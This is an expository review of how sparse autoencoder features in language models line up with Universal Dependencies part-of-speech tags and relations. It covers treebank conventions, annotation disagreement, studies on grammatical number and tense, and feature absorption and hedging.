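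The English Web Treebank tags *before* as SCONJ 108 times, ADP 64 times and ADV 43 times, according to Universal Dependencies (UD), though the word means much the same in *before she left*, *before lunch* and *the day before*. Huddleston and Pullum's *Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* (2002) treats all three uses as prepositions that differ in what they combine with, just as *know* is a verb whether or not a clause follows it. Traditional grammar separates them, as UD does, and it isn't obvious which scheme has the better grammar.

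The choice greatly affects scores. In GUM, Universal Dependencies tags the words *for*, *of*, *by*, *in* and *after* as ADP 12,957 times and as SCONJ 643 times. Suppose a feature fires on exactly these 13,600 tokens. Its precision is 0.95 against ADP and 0.05 against SCONJ, but it would be 1.0 against IN if annotators applied the Penn rule to the same texts. Someone looking for subordinating conjunctions would probably discard this feature, even though the Penn rule puts all these tokens under one tag.

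One of the GUM examples is the headline *Parents prosecuted after homeopathic treatment leads to daughter's death*. Here *after* is tagged SCONJ only because *leads* comes three words later. At *after*, a left-to-right model has processed only *Parents prosecuted after*, and even the next two words could follow a preposition, so no feature on *after* could reliably match the label. Labeling every *after* as a preposition would be correct for 139 of the 232 ADP and SCONJ uses in GUM, or 60 percent. Earlier words may allow a somewhat better guess.

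Santorini tells Penn annotators to tag a mistaken word as it stands, while UD gives it the category of the word the writer intended. GUM accordingly lists *then* as one of the forms of the conjunction *than*. Under the Penn rules, both modifiers in *income tax return* are nouns, but the hyphenated modifier in *income-tax return* is an adjective. When scored against the Penn adjective tag, the attributive-modifier feature from the *stone wall* example would therefore count as a hit if the writer typed the hyphen and as a false alarm if the writer left it out.

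### *Like* and *well*

According to Universal Dependencies' counts, the word *like* has seven tags in GUM. It is most often tagged as an adposition (ADP, 311 times), as in *my hair looks like a mess*, and almost as often as an interjection (INTJ, 295 times), as in *like on Saturdays and Wednesdays*. *Well* is tagged as an adverb (ADV) 222 times and as an interjection 182 times, as in *well that's kind of bogus*.

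However, one UD rule, if applied strictly, would arguably keep *well* an adverb. The Armenian version of Universal Dependencies' *INTJ* has annotators keep a word in its main class when people use it as an exclamation, so the word for 'God' is a NOUN even in 'for God's sake'. The Portuguese version has the same rule, with a note that the treebank didn't yet comply.

English practice has a different origin. An older Universal Dependencies page for English, also titled *INTJ*, equates the tag with Penn's UH, and Santorini lists *well* under UH together with *oh*, *please* and *yes*. But a later entry in her manual classifies *well* as an adjective when it means the opposite of *sick* and as an adverb otherwise, without mentioning interjections. An annotator would therefore choose UH after looking up the tag but the adverb tag after looking up the word.

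There is some reason to label this *like* an interjection, since speakers can usually drop it without changing what the sentence describes, which is not true of the preposition *like*. But its main similarity to *ouch* is that neither fits any other category.

Together, *like*, *well* and *so* make up 637 of GUM's 2,480 INTJ tokens. A feature that fired on all the other INTJ tokens, such as *yeah*, *uh* and *oh*, and on nothing else would have a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.74 and an F1 of 0.85. If the annotators had left *like*, *well* and *so* in their usual classes, the same feature would have a perfect score. Bondielli and colleagues suspect that annotation conventions like this explain some of the stray activations they found for INTJ.

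### Content words and function words as heads

Conventions affect UD's relations as well as its tags. Each relation links a dependent to a head, and when one is a content word and the other a function word, UD makes the content word the head. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), a variant Gerdes and colleagues proposed in 2018, makes prepositions, auxiliaries and forms of *be* the heads instead. The table compares the two analyses of *The sky is blue* and *They relied on the evidence*.

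| Word | Head in UD | Head in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| *sky* | *blue* | *is* |
| *is* | *blue* | none (root of the sentence) |
| *blue* | none (root of the sentence) | *is* |
| *on* | *evidence* | *relied* |
| *evidence* | *relied* | *on* |

De Marneffe and colleagues prefer content heads because they make trees for different languages more alike. Waskia, a language of Papua New Guinea, has no word for 'are' in 'the houses are new'. If the subject depends directly on 'new', the Waskia and English trees share their main link. This also helps programs that extract facts from text, since 'sky' and 'blue' are directly connected in 'the sky is blue'. De Marneffe and colleagues concede that their trees don't always show how words group into phrases, which SUD is designed to preserve. Programs can convert most of one scheme into the other, so the disagreement is largely about how to represent the same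 facts.

In a sentence such as *The sky is blue*, a feature that fires on sentence roots would have to fire on *blue* to match the annotation in Universal Dependencies (UD), and on *is* to match the annotation in Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD). A feature's score against part-of-speech tags would be the same under both schemes, because SUD keeps UD's tags.

In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) trained probes to recover UD trees and SUD trees from the activations of ELMo and BERT, two early language models, in 13 languages. Both models fit UD better overall, though the result varied by language and layer. This could mean that the models themselves treat content words as heads, as UD does. But the size of the preference was related to how much the two kinds of tree differed in shape, so part of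 it may reflect which shapes are easier for a probe to recover. In either case, how well the same models fit the trees depended on the annotation scheme.

### Errors and debatable labels

Some treebank labels are wrong, and others are open to argument. Programs that learn to tag provide evidence about both. *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* (Manning) reports that by 2011 such programs agreed with the treebank on about 97.3 percent of tokens. They matched it on every token in only 56 percent of sentences, because newspaper sentences often have more than twenty words, and each word is a chance for a mismatch.

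Manning examined the causes of the remaining errors, and lecture slides from UT Austin summarize the results. Words that were new to the tagger accounted for 4.5 percent of the errors, and known words with a tag they had never had in training accounted for another 4.5 percent. The tagger could plausibly have got 16 percent right, and about 20 percent involved difficult linguistics. In more than half of the errors, the correct tag was unclear or the treebank's own label was inconsistent or wrong. For example, *set* in *They set up absurd situations* could be present or past tense, and *discontinued* in *discontinued operations* could be an adjective or a participle.

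Doubtful labels account for more than half of the tagger's 2.7 percent error rate, or more than 1.35 percent of all tokens. The true share of tokens with doubtful labels is probably higher, because this count includes only tokens on which the tagger and the treebank disagreed. It misses any treebank mistakes that the tagger learned to repeat.

Manning, himself one of the designers of Universal Dependencies (UD), saw little left to gain from better machine learning and expected more from better linguistic description. He thought better description had limits too, because some words may not belong in any of a small number of categories, and conventions for labeling them make annotation consistent without much linguistic basis.

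In *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?* (2014), Plank, Hovy and Søgaard compared annotators' choices in several part-of-speech data sets. The same disagreements recurred across kinds of text and, to some extent, across languages, which would be unlikely if they came from inattention. Plank and colleagues judged most of them to be debatable cases rather than errors. Even when annotators had no guidelines, only about 2 percent of their choices lacked any linguistic motivation. Researchers now often call such disagreement human label variation. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), Plank argued that it matters at every stage, from collecting data to evaluating models.

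Santorini's Penn manual lets annotators record two tags separated by a slash when the context doesn't determine which applies, as in *The Duchess was entertaining last night*. More context would help there, because the doubt is about whether the writer meant that the Duchess was amusing or that she had guests. It wouldn't help with *discontinued operations*, since everyone understands the phrase and the doubt is about the categories.

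A UD treebank gives each word exactly one tag, so it records neither kind of doubt. In the English Web Treebank, most relations come from a single annotator, and software produced most of the UD tags with very little manual correction, as Universal Dependencies acknowledges. Where only one annotation exists, there is no way to tell which labels a second annotator would have disputed.

### How disagreement limits a feature's score

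Suppose a feature tracks a category perfectly, and the category has $N$ tokens in a corpus. The treebank gives a fraction $m$ of those tokens some other label, and wrongly gives the category's label to $aN$ other tokens. The feature then fires $N$ times, the label occurs $(1 - m + a)N$ times, and they coincide $(1 - m)N$ times. The best F1 that this perfect feature can reach is

$$F_1 = \frac{2(1-m)}{2 - m + a}$$

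If $m$ and $a$ are both 0.05, the limit is 0.95. For a category that covers 6 percent of tokens, as adjectives do in GUM, these mistakes affect only 0.6 percent of the corpus. A treebank with 99.4 percent of its tags correct could therefore lower a perfect adjective feature's score by five points.

However, five points of random error couldn't explain why the attributive-modifier feature had an F1 of only 0.67 against ADJ in the invented corpus. Anyone who blames the treebank for a low score usually has to point to a convention, such as the ones for *like* or for *stone* in *stone wall*, and show how many tokens it affects.

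Random annotation mistakes limit the scores of every feature and every classifier, since they have no pattern to learn. Conventions do follow a pattern, so a probe trained on the labels can learn to label *well* an interjection at the start of a remark. The probe can even agree with the treebank more often than two people who haven't read the manual agree with each other. A sparse autoencoder isn't trained on labels, so it will reproduce a convention only if that helps with reconstruction. A high probe score alongside low scores for single features is therefore compatible with a model that handles English well without particularly needing UD's rules.

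Researchers could check how much debatable labels contribute to the mismatch by having two or more annotators label the same text and scoring the feature separately on the tokens where they agree. If the mismatch nearly disappears there, debatable labels were a large part of the problem. If the feature still misses ordinary adjectives that nobody disputes, the mismatch has another cause. This check won't expose a convention that all the annotators follow, so it works best when they haven't been trained on the same manual.

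### Labels for constructions on top of UD

A treebank can record both general categories and constructions. UD already allows subtypes of its relations, such as acl:relcl for relative clauses. More ambitiously, *UCxn* (Weissweiler, Böbel and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate layer of labels for whole constructions that leaves the UD tags and relations in place. Its case study covers ten languages and five families of constructions, including conditionals, questions and resultatives. The team includes Joakim Nivre, one of UD's designers, and Croft.

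The layer distinguishes resultatives from other constructions that share the same UD relation. In *The cold froze the pond solid*, UD links *solid* to the verb with the relation xcomp, which it also uses for *great* in *They looked great* and for *take* in *She told Fred to take the job*. A feature that fired only on result phrases like *solid* would have high precision but very low recall against xcomp, and a researcher might take it for a fragment of an xcomp feature. The same feature could match a resultative label well.

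Weissweiler and colleagues found their examples largely by searching for patterns in existing UD trees. Their construction labels therefore reflect some of UD's decisions and aren't fully independent evidence that constructions are more basic than categories. With these labels, researchers can still score one feature against both constructions and categories on the same sentences, with the construction named in advance.

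### The case for a conventional standard

UD's designers could fairly object to much of this criticism. None of their six aims is to describe categories in a speaker's mind, let alone in a language model. In that respect UD's labels resemble the comparative concepts that Haspelmath defends. A researcher who requires a good feature to match ADJ is adding an assumption that isn't part of the scheme.

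De Marneffe and colleagues, who designed UD, call it a coherent theory and believe that languages have a common structure for it to capture. They connect its three basic units (nominals, clauses and modifiers) with Croft's functions of reference, predication and modification. If they are right, a model that has learned English should show some trace of these divisions, and a complete failure to find one would need explaining.

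A fixed standard is useful even where it is arbitrary. If two teams score their autoencoders on the same model against the same release of GUM, both face the same rule about *like* and the same doubtful participles. The rule may lower both scores, but it is unlikely to account for a large difference between them. The scores would not be comparable if each team wrote its own labels.

The conventions also matter mainly for borderline cases. Annotators disagree about *discontinued* and *began*, but practically any scheme for English makes *dog* a noun and *tall* an adjective in *the tall dog*. If a supposed noun feature misses *well* in *an artesian well*, it has failed on a case that the guidelines don't make difficult.

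## Studies comparing sparse features with grammatical labels

Bondielli and colleagues treated GUM's tags as a fixed standard and measured how many sparse features it takes to recover each one. Every tag required more than one feature, and the groups of features they found often also fire on words with other tags. Researchers who studied number, gender and tense found a closer match between features and labels, but they used different tests, which may explain part of the difference.

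### How many features each tag needs

The team took activations from layer 30 of LLaMA-3-8B, just before the output, and used an SAE to turn each one into 131,072 feature values. When the model splits a word into pieces, they used the activation on the first piece, which can miss useful evidence. If the model splits *sharpness* into *sharp* and *ness*, the activation on *sharp* is computed before the model processes the ending that makes the word a noun.

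In training a probe for each tag, the team penalized weights, which drives most of them to zero, but 10,043 features still had some weight in the NOUN probe, and 645 in the probe for coordinating conjunctions (CCONJ). To find a smaller group for each tag, they calculated the coverage of the $k$ features that counted most in its favor:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_c(k) = \frac{\text{tokens with tag } c \text{ on which at least one of the top } k \text{ features fires}}{\text{all tokens with tag } c}$$

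The group for a tag is the shortest list of features whose coverage reaches 0.95. Coverage doesn't measure false alarms, so a short list doesn't prove that its features fit the tag. For example, a feature that fired on every word in the corpus would cover any tag by itself.

A classifier that used only the 498 features in these groups tagged 87 percent of words correctly in cross-validation (training on part of the data and testing on the rest, in rotation), about as well as one that used the whole dictionary. Accuracy fell to 69 percent when the team replaced half of the 498 with random features, and to 24 percent when they replaced all of them. Random features are a weak comparison, though, because most features in a dictionary this large are inactive on almost every word. Labeling every word a noun would get about 17 percent right.

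The table gives results for nine of the tags. Precision and recall are for the classifier with 498 features. They were calculated over 177,410 words, which is about the size of GUM's training portion, so they may be based on training data and slightly too high.

| Tag | Features in group | Precision | Recall | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOUN | 34 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| VERB | 52 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
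| ADJ | 81 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| ADV | 72 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| INTJ | 38 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| ADP | 16 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| SCONJ | 17 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| DET (determiners) | 11 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| CCONJ | 4 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.26 |

Distinctiveness makes up for what coverage leaves out. Let $M_{c,c'}$ be the share of words with tag $c$ on which at least one feature from the group for tag $c'$ fires. Then

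$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}}$$

NOUN would score 1 if only the noun group fired on nouns, and 1/17, or 0.06, if all 17 groups fired on them equally often. On the part of GUM that the team held back for testing, the average over all tags was 0.27. Most groups fire on about 95 percent of their own words, so this average means that a typical word activates three or four groups at once, whereas an interjection activates almost ten.

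The groups were not more selective on very simple sentences. The team made the test sentences by filling templates such as *I see the dog*, *There is a dog* and *I walk* with 160 nouns and 20 verbs. Average precision on these sentences was only 0.19, which means about four wrong groups fired for every right one. Features that respond to a sentence's first word explain some of these errors. When the team put *1.* in front of *I saw the cute cat*, the features that had fired on *I* fired on the *1* instead. But precision was still only about 0.21 in the longest templates, such as *I have a loyal dog.*, where the first word is only one of five or six tokens.

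### Word forms and context

The controls make the tagging accuracy less impressive. A probe on SAE features from near the end of the model reached an accuracy of 0.88 and a macro F1 (the plain average of the F1 scores for the 17 tags) of 0.78. A probe on the model's word embeddings reached the same scores. Embeddings are the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before it processes any context, so *drink* has the same embedding in *to drink* and *the drink*. The probe on SAE features therefore did no better than a classifier with no information about the surrounding words.

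Bondielli and colleagues value the SAE because it breaks the information into parts they can inspect, and they don't claim that SAEs make better probes. Their SAE probe used only about an eighth as many inputs. But its accuracy can't show that the features follow a word's role in its sentence, because the word alone is enough to reach that score. The raw activations at layer 30 did better, with an accuracy of 0.92 and a macro F1 of 0.84, so the model evidently has some further information about tags that the SAE probe misses.

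To test for memorization, the team gave each word form an arbitrary tag, the same one wherever the form occurred, and retrained the probe. A probe that only memorized forms should learn arbitrary tags as easily as real ones. The retrained probe reached an accuracy of only 0.54 and a macro F1 of 0.42, so the team concludes that word identity plays a minor role.

That conclusion seems too strong. The control rules out a probe that stores every word separately, but a probe could also rely on similarities between words. *Dog*, *cat* and *horse* have similar embeddings and the same real tag, while arbitrary tagging would give them unrelated tags. The gap of 34 points in accuracy therefore suggests that the features group words roughly as word classes do, but it is weak evidence that they respond to how a word is used in a particular sentence. In Croft's terms, the features could encode which slots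 a word can fill, but not which slot it fills in that sentence.

The team attributes the difference between the 4 features for CCONJ and the 81 for ADJ mainly to how varied the words are, so it does not necessarily show that the model has a neater category of conjunctions than of adjectives. English has only a handful of coordinating conjunctions, so one feature for each common word could cover nearly all of them without any feature for the category. The template sentences support this explanation. The determiner group behaved the same way every time when the determiner was always *the*, and varied only in templates that also allowed *a*, *an* or no determiner. Small closed classes are therefore a poor test of whether features capture general categories. This also weakens the *Feature Hedging* test, where six of the seven tags are small closed classes.

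Results from other layers show that a small group can be misleading. The total number of features hardly changed (530 at layer 2, 501 at layer 15 and 498 at layer 30), but the number needed for single tags changed a lot. Adpositions needed 71, 35 and 16 features at these layers, and nouns needed 12, 38 and 34. Nouns had their smallest group at layer 2, but average distinctiveness there was 0.15, less than half the 0.32 at layer 15, which suggests that those 12 features also fire on many other words.

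### Explaining the confusions

The ADJ group often fires on nouns, probably mainly because adjectives and nouns share syntactic contexts. Nouns often follow both *old* and *stone*, and activations this close to the output should largely reflect what the model predicts next. UD labels *stone* as a noun in *stone wall*, so the overlap counts as an error.

The classifier that combines all 498 features avoids labeling many modifying nouns as adjectives. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly labeled about 1,700 words as adjectives. If noun-noun compounds are spread evenly through GUM, the same portion contains about 2,900 of them. Even if every false adjective were a modifying noun, the classifier would have kept about 1,200 modifying nouns out of the adjective class. It may have done so because words like *stone* are usually nouns. Still, a group of features can match UD's convention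 reasonably well even if no single feature does.

Subordinating conjunctions and adpositions are confused because they share word forms, such as *after*. About a third of the words that the classifier labeled SCONJ were something else. A left-to-right model can't avoid some of the confusion between the two classes, but Penn's single tag for both, IN, would remove all of it. Tagging conventions can't explain why the SCONJ group also overlaps with verbs, which the team attributes to regularities of position.

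Verbs and nouns can also share forms, as in *to drink* and *the drink*, but here the preceding word shows which is which, and almost every annotation scheme distinguishes them. A feature that fires on both is responding to the word form, and the mismatch is not due to the annotators or the word order.

Interjections are the hardest case. The convention of tagging certain uses of *like* and *well* as INTJ must account for some of the errors, but probably not most. The classifier wrongly labeled about 2,900 words as interjections, while the whole of GUM contains only 533 prepositional uses of *like* and adverbial uses of *well* combined. Including *so* and other uses of *like* would raise the second figure.

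Rarity may matter more. The classifier also over-predicts the other rare tags, with a precision of 0.33 for symbols and 0.14 for X, the tag for words that fit nowhere else. The team's single-tag probes gave rare tags extra weight in training, and a final classifier trained the same way would tend to over-predict them. Position could also matter, since interjections often open an utterance and so should activate the features that respond to first words. This might be why so many groups fire on them.

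### A broader class of words

If single tags fit badly, a broader class may fit better. Sun and colleagues tested this on the frequently active features of Gemma 2 2B, using about 200,000 words from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English with its own part-of-speech tags. They simplified the tags and measured how well each one predicts whether a feature fires. Their measure was AUC, which for a yes-or-no prediction comes to

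$$\mathrm{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{label} \mid \text{fires}) + P(\text{no label} \mid \text{does not fire})\right]$$

A label unrelated to the feature has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect match has an AUC of 1. Most of the simplified classes, such as verbs, predicted the features poorly, though nouns and proper nouns together did better. The team then merged nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into a class of "meaningful words", and the AUC reached about 0.8 for many features in the early layers.

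This class combines all of UD's open classes except interjections, so it isn't arbitrary. But an AUC of 0.8 indicates only a partial match. If the two probabilities are equal, one in five firings falls on a word outside the class. Sun and colleagues also formed the class after the narrower ones had failed, though a single class that fits many features is less suspicious than a new label for each feature.

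Some of the features divide words in ways that no treebank does. In one pair at layer 2, one feature fires on content words, while its opposite fires on proper nouns as well as function words such as *the* and *in*. A scheme with open and closed classes would group proper nouns with the content words.

### Tense and other contrasts in minimal pairs

Researchers have found much closer matches by comparing sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected 145 linguistic phenomena from textbooks, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. For each phenomenon, they prepared 50 sentences that contain it and 50 edited versions that don't. For *be* as a linking verb, one pair is *My grandmother was a nurse* and *My grandmother worked as a nurse*.

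They then searched SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B for features that respond to the edit. Their sufficiency score is the probability that adding the phenomenon switches a feature on, and their necessity score is the probability that removing it switches the feature off. For the features they selected, the harmonic mean of the two scores averaged 0.75 for English morphology and 0.82 for English syntax. One past-tense feature fired on all 80 past-tense test cases and on none of the 80 cases for each of the endings *-er*, *-ing*, *-less* and *-ness*.

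These scores are hard to compare with those for GUM. Jing and colleagues chose the best features from a very large dictionary and scored them on the same sentence pairs, which favors chance matches. A high score on these pairs could also have a simpler explanation. A feature that responds only to the word *was* would pass the test on the grandmother sentences, but in ordinary text it would miss every linking verb other than *was* and fire on every passive with *was*.

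Many of the syntactic phenomena in the collection are constructions, such as passives, tag questions and cleft sentences (*It was Jack who left*). Edits for constructions often change several words, while those for morphology may change only an ending. The syntactic phenomena may therefore have a higher average just because constructions are easier to detect, rather than because they are a better standard.

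A good match also didn't guarantee much influence on the model's output. When Jing and colleagues amplified past-tense features, GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the past tense more prominent in 12 percent of outputs, compared with 4 percent for random features. When they switched the features off, it rated the past tense less prominent in 48 percent, compared with 44 percent for random features. They suspect that other features compensate when one is missing. If so, even a past-tense feature with a nearly perfect score is one of several that contribute to the past tense in the output.

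### Features shared across languages

*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) uses UD treebanks in 23 languages. UD records properties such as number, gender and tense separately from word class. For each property and language, the team trained a probe on activations from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and of the multilingual Aya-23-8B. They then estimated how strongly each sparse feature influenced the probe's decision and kept the 32 most influential.

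For the same property, these sets of 32 features overlapped by up to 50 percent between languages, which means that two languages shared about 21 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Sets for different properties overlapped much less, by 13.9 percent on average. Masculine and singular, however, shared 40.6 percent, probably because adjectives and pronouns in many languages mark gender and number with a single form.

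When the team next removed all the features shared by at least two languages, the average accuracy of the Llama probes fell to 61 percent, which the team regards as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered accuracy to 64 percent. Most of the probes' accuracy above chance therefore depends on a fairly small set of features shared across languages.

This is a better fit than Bondielli and colleagues found for word classes, but it is not a one-to-one match between properties and features. The team kept 32 features for each property, close to the 34 in the NOUN group, but it fixed that number in advance. The probes also used activations summed over all the tokens in a sentence, so they don't show whether a feature fires on exactly the plural words.

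Removing features from a probe's input shows what the probe relies on, but the model may rely on something else. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also changed single features while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation without affecting the other properties. But they had to set the features to unnaturally high values, tuned for each language and property, and the output was sometimes nonsense.

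Jing and colleagues found less sharing between English and Chinese for morphology and syntax than for meaning and language use, which seems to contradict this. But their comparison included only two morphological phenomena. Chinese verbs also have no tense endings, so the two languages may have less morphology to share.

### Number from noun to verb

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, published in November 2026, Jacob Solinsky and Serguei Pakhomov traced the plural from a sentence's subject to its verb. They paired sentence openings such as *The man that the dog bites* with versions that had a plural subject (*men*). They then swapped the value of a feature between the two and measured how this changed the model's preference between the singular and plural forms of 367 verbs. On their scale, 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means the plural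 opening led to the same preference as the singular one.

In the larger models they tested, a single feature at the embedding layer had the strongest effect in every set of sentences. The score for removing this feature's plural value was 0.56 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.46 in Llama 3.1 8B for sentences like the pair above, and 1.10 and 0.88 when the verb's subject was the noun right before it. A few weaker features helped in some sentence types.

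The much smaller Pythia-70m had seven or eight such features, which divided plural nouns by meaning. One was strongest on people and organizations, such as *farmers* and *companies*, another on objects, such as *lamps* and *screws*, and a third on religion, art and learning, such as *churches* and *poems*. If each feature fires mainly on its own group, it would have high precision but low recall against a plural label, as a feature for part of the adjective class does against ADJ. Splitting therefore occurs with number as well as word class. Because several features behaved almost identically, Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that the SAE also split some that should have been one.

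The researchers found only one embedding feature that marked the singular, in Llama. The models apparently treat a noun as singular unless something marks it as plural. UD labels both singular and plural, so anyone looking for a singular feature at this layer would find almost nothing. The models still choose singular verbs reliably, so a missing feature doesn't always mean that a model fails to make the distinction.

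Number also becomes more dependent on context deeper in the network. One Pythia feature promotes plural verbs only when other words come between the subject and the verb. But a feature that favors English plural verbs also favors the French *sont*, the Portuguese *são* and the Italian *hanno*. Solinsky and Pakhomov thus found some features narrower than the English plural category and one that also applies beyond English.

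### Dependency relations without an autoencoder

An uneven fit with treebank labels also appears without an SAE. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, studied 41 dependency relations in a version of the Penn Treebank. They trained a probe to map a model's activations into a space where words close together in the dependency tree are also close together. Linking nearby words in that space gives a predicted tree, and a relation's score is the share of its links that appear in the predicted tree. They trained the probe on the trees but not on the names of the relations.

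Relations with fixed wording, such as multiword expressions and passive auxiliaries, scored highest. Adverbial clauses scored lowest. In *the cookies burned because I forgot them*, for example, the probe has to link *burned* with *forgot*. Frequency doesn't explain the difference, since adverbial clauses are about as common in the corpus as passive auxiliaries.

One better explanation is distance. Another is the variety of the words that can be the head of the relation, which the team measured with a form of entropy that allows for similar words:

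$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \sum_y Z_{xy}\,p(y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often the word $x$ is the head, and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity of two words, from 0 to 1. Eight equally common and completely unrelated heads give 3 bits, while eight near-synonyms give almost 0. For BERT, the relation between these properties and the score was

$$\text{score} \approx 1.045 - 0.082\,H - 0.252\,\mu + 0.163\,\sigma$$

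where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the distance between the two words. Doubling the typical distance lowers the score by about 17 percentage points, and each extra bit of variety among the heads lowers it by about 8. Together, the three properties explain 74 percent of the variation between relations. Vigneaux and colleagues found similar results in four other models, two of which process text from left to right.

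The variety of the dependents had no comparable effect. Vigneaux and colleagues take the effect of head variety as a sign that the models' grasp of syntax depends on particular words and is less abstract than the labels. The effect could also come from the labels. Coordination can join nouns, adjectives, verbs or whole clauses, so its heads vary widely partly because one label covers several patterns. A construction grammarian would expect such a label to fit badly even if the model had learned each pattern perfectly. Scoring noun coordination and clause coordination separately, with distance held constant, would help decide between the two explanations.

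### Why number fits better than word class

The tests for number in English mostly agree. A plural noun takes *these* rather than *this*, agrees with a plural verb, and is replaced by the pronoun *they*, with few exceptions, such as *the committee are*. The tests for adjectives conflict much more, as in the earlier examples of *alive* and *entire*. If a model learns categories from the constructions in which words occur, it should learn a more unified category where the constructions agree.

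Number is also directly useful for prediction. After *the dogs in the park*, a model should predict *are* rather than *is* because *dogs* is plural, and the same kind of signal from noun to verb works for thousands of nouns. Word class also affects prediction, but differently in each construction, so a model may gain less from a single signal for "adjective".

The plural ending can't be the full explanation, although it seems a more obvious one. Pythia generally treats a common plural such as *dogs* as one token with its own number, unrelated to the number for *dog*. The model's input for these words therefore doesn't show the shared *-s* that an English speaker would notice, and the model has to learn from use that *dogs* and *lamps* have something in common.

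The contrast does count against dismissing SAEs entirely. The dominant plural feature comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model in which ADJ needed 81 features, so SAEs can isolate a grammatical property in a model of this kind. But the two results come from different dictionaries and layers, and SAEs can vary from one training run to the next.

Above all, the tests for number and word class were not equally hard. The number results come from selected sentence pairs and effects on verbs, while the word-class results count every word in a varied corpus. A fair comparison would score the dominant plural feature on every noun in GUM, and would use pairs such as *the drink* and *to drink* to look for noun and verb features. If the plural feature then missed many plurals or fired on other words, much of number's apparent advantage over word class would disappear.

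## Testing whether the autoencoder causes the mismatch

The autoencoder may cause part of the mismatch with word classes, because it can make its code sparser by splitting a general category. Suppose a model adds a component $g$ to its activation on every adjective, and a further component $a$ when the adjective is attributive. The autoencoder's dictionary could have one feature with direction $g$ that fires on all adjectives, and another with direction $a$ that fires on the attributive ones. It could instead have a feature with direction $g + a$ that fires on attributive adjectives, and one with direction $g$ that fires only on the rest. The table compares the two dictionaries when 60 percent of adjectives are attributive.

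| | General feature plus attributive feature | Narrow features only |
|---|---|---|
| Active features on an attributive adjective | 2 ($g$ and $a$) | 1 ($g + a$) |
| Active features on any other adjective | 1 ($g$) | 1 ($g$) |
| Average per adjective | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Reconstruction | exact | exact |
| Recall of the $g$ feature against ADJ | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Training therefore favors the narrow dictionary, even though the model in this example has a fully general adjective component. The advantage is smaller in SAEs that penalize the sum of the activations instead of the number of active features. If $g$ and $a$ are orthogonal and have length 1, and the decoder's directions also have length 1, the narrow dictionary lowers the average of this penalty from 1.6 to about 1.25.

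Researchers call this effect feature absorption. *Feature Hedging* gives the example of a feature for US cities that doesn't activate on New York and Detroit, where features for the individual cities activate instead. An encoder can easily learn this. If the encoder weights of the $g$ feature are $g - a$, its score is 1 on an ordinary adjective and 0 on an attributive one. But absorption is visible in the decoder, because the narrow feature's direction still contains $g$.

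A dictionary with room for only one adjective feature has a different problem. The feature can fire on all adjectives, but training mixes some of $a$ into its direction because this reduces the reconstruction error. If the same direction both detects and rebuilds the adjectives, the best choice here is about $g + 0.72a$. *Feature Hedging* calls this effect hedging. In its toy model, the narrower property was present 20 percent of the time instead of 60, and the mixture contained about a quarter as much of the narrower direction as of the general one. The same calculation predicts 0.24 for that case.

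Hedging can also cause false positives. If the model adds $a$ to its activation on *stone* in *the stone wall*, a feature with direction $g + 0.72a$ will fire there, though more weakly than on an adjective. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, hedging decreased as dictionaries grew from 128 to 65,536 features but never disappeared. Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, so changing the size tends to reduce one problem and worsen the other.

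### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can find out how often SAEs distort categories by testing them on data whose categories are already known. In an artificial-grammar experiment, *Projecting Assumptions* also found that features associated with different parts of speech fired on the same tokens in ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. The F1 scores of the ReLU and JumpReLU features peaked at different sparsity levels for different parts of speech, so no single sparsity level was best for the whole grammar.

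The team attributes these failures to geometry. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a category only if one such boundary separates it from all the others. In a simpler test with clusters of points in a plane, these features never scored above 0.5 on a cluster that no single boundary could isolate. TopK has to use the same number of features on every token, but some parts of speech vary in more dimensions than others and need more features.

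SpaDE, the design with perfect scores, measures how far an activation is from a set of learned reference points, so its features can enclose a cluster. The team built it for data with these properties, which makes its success less surprising. SpaDE also separated words of the same part of speech by their position in the sentence more than the other designs did. A dictionary can therefore have a perfect part-of-speech feature and still contain finer divisions that nobody would count as separate word classes.

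Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested SAEs on existing models with sentences such as *the actor will see the chef*. They used 77 occupations and five verbs, and counted each word in each position as a concept, such as *actor* as subject. Their quality score is the probability that a feature is more active on a sentence with the concept than on one without it, so a useless feature scores 50 percent. They compared ordinary top-k SAEs with supervised SAEs, which learn from the correct concepts, and with SAEs they built from a formula that combines word and position vectors.

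| Model | Top-k | Supervised | Constructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.52% | 99.99% | 99.77% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.63% | 97.26% | 99.98% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.84% | 99.40% | 99.53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.11% | 99.78% | 94.92% |
| OLMo2-13B | 93.97% | 99.85% | 99.32% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.94% | 99.45% | 99.92% |

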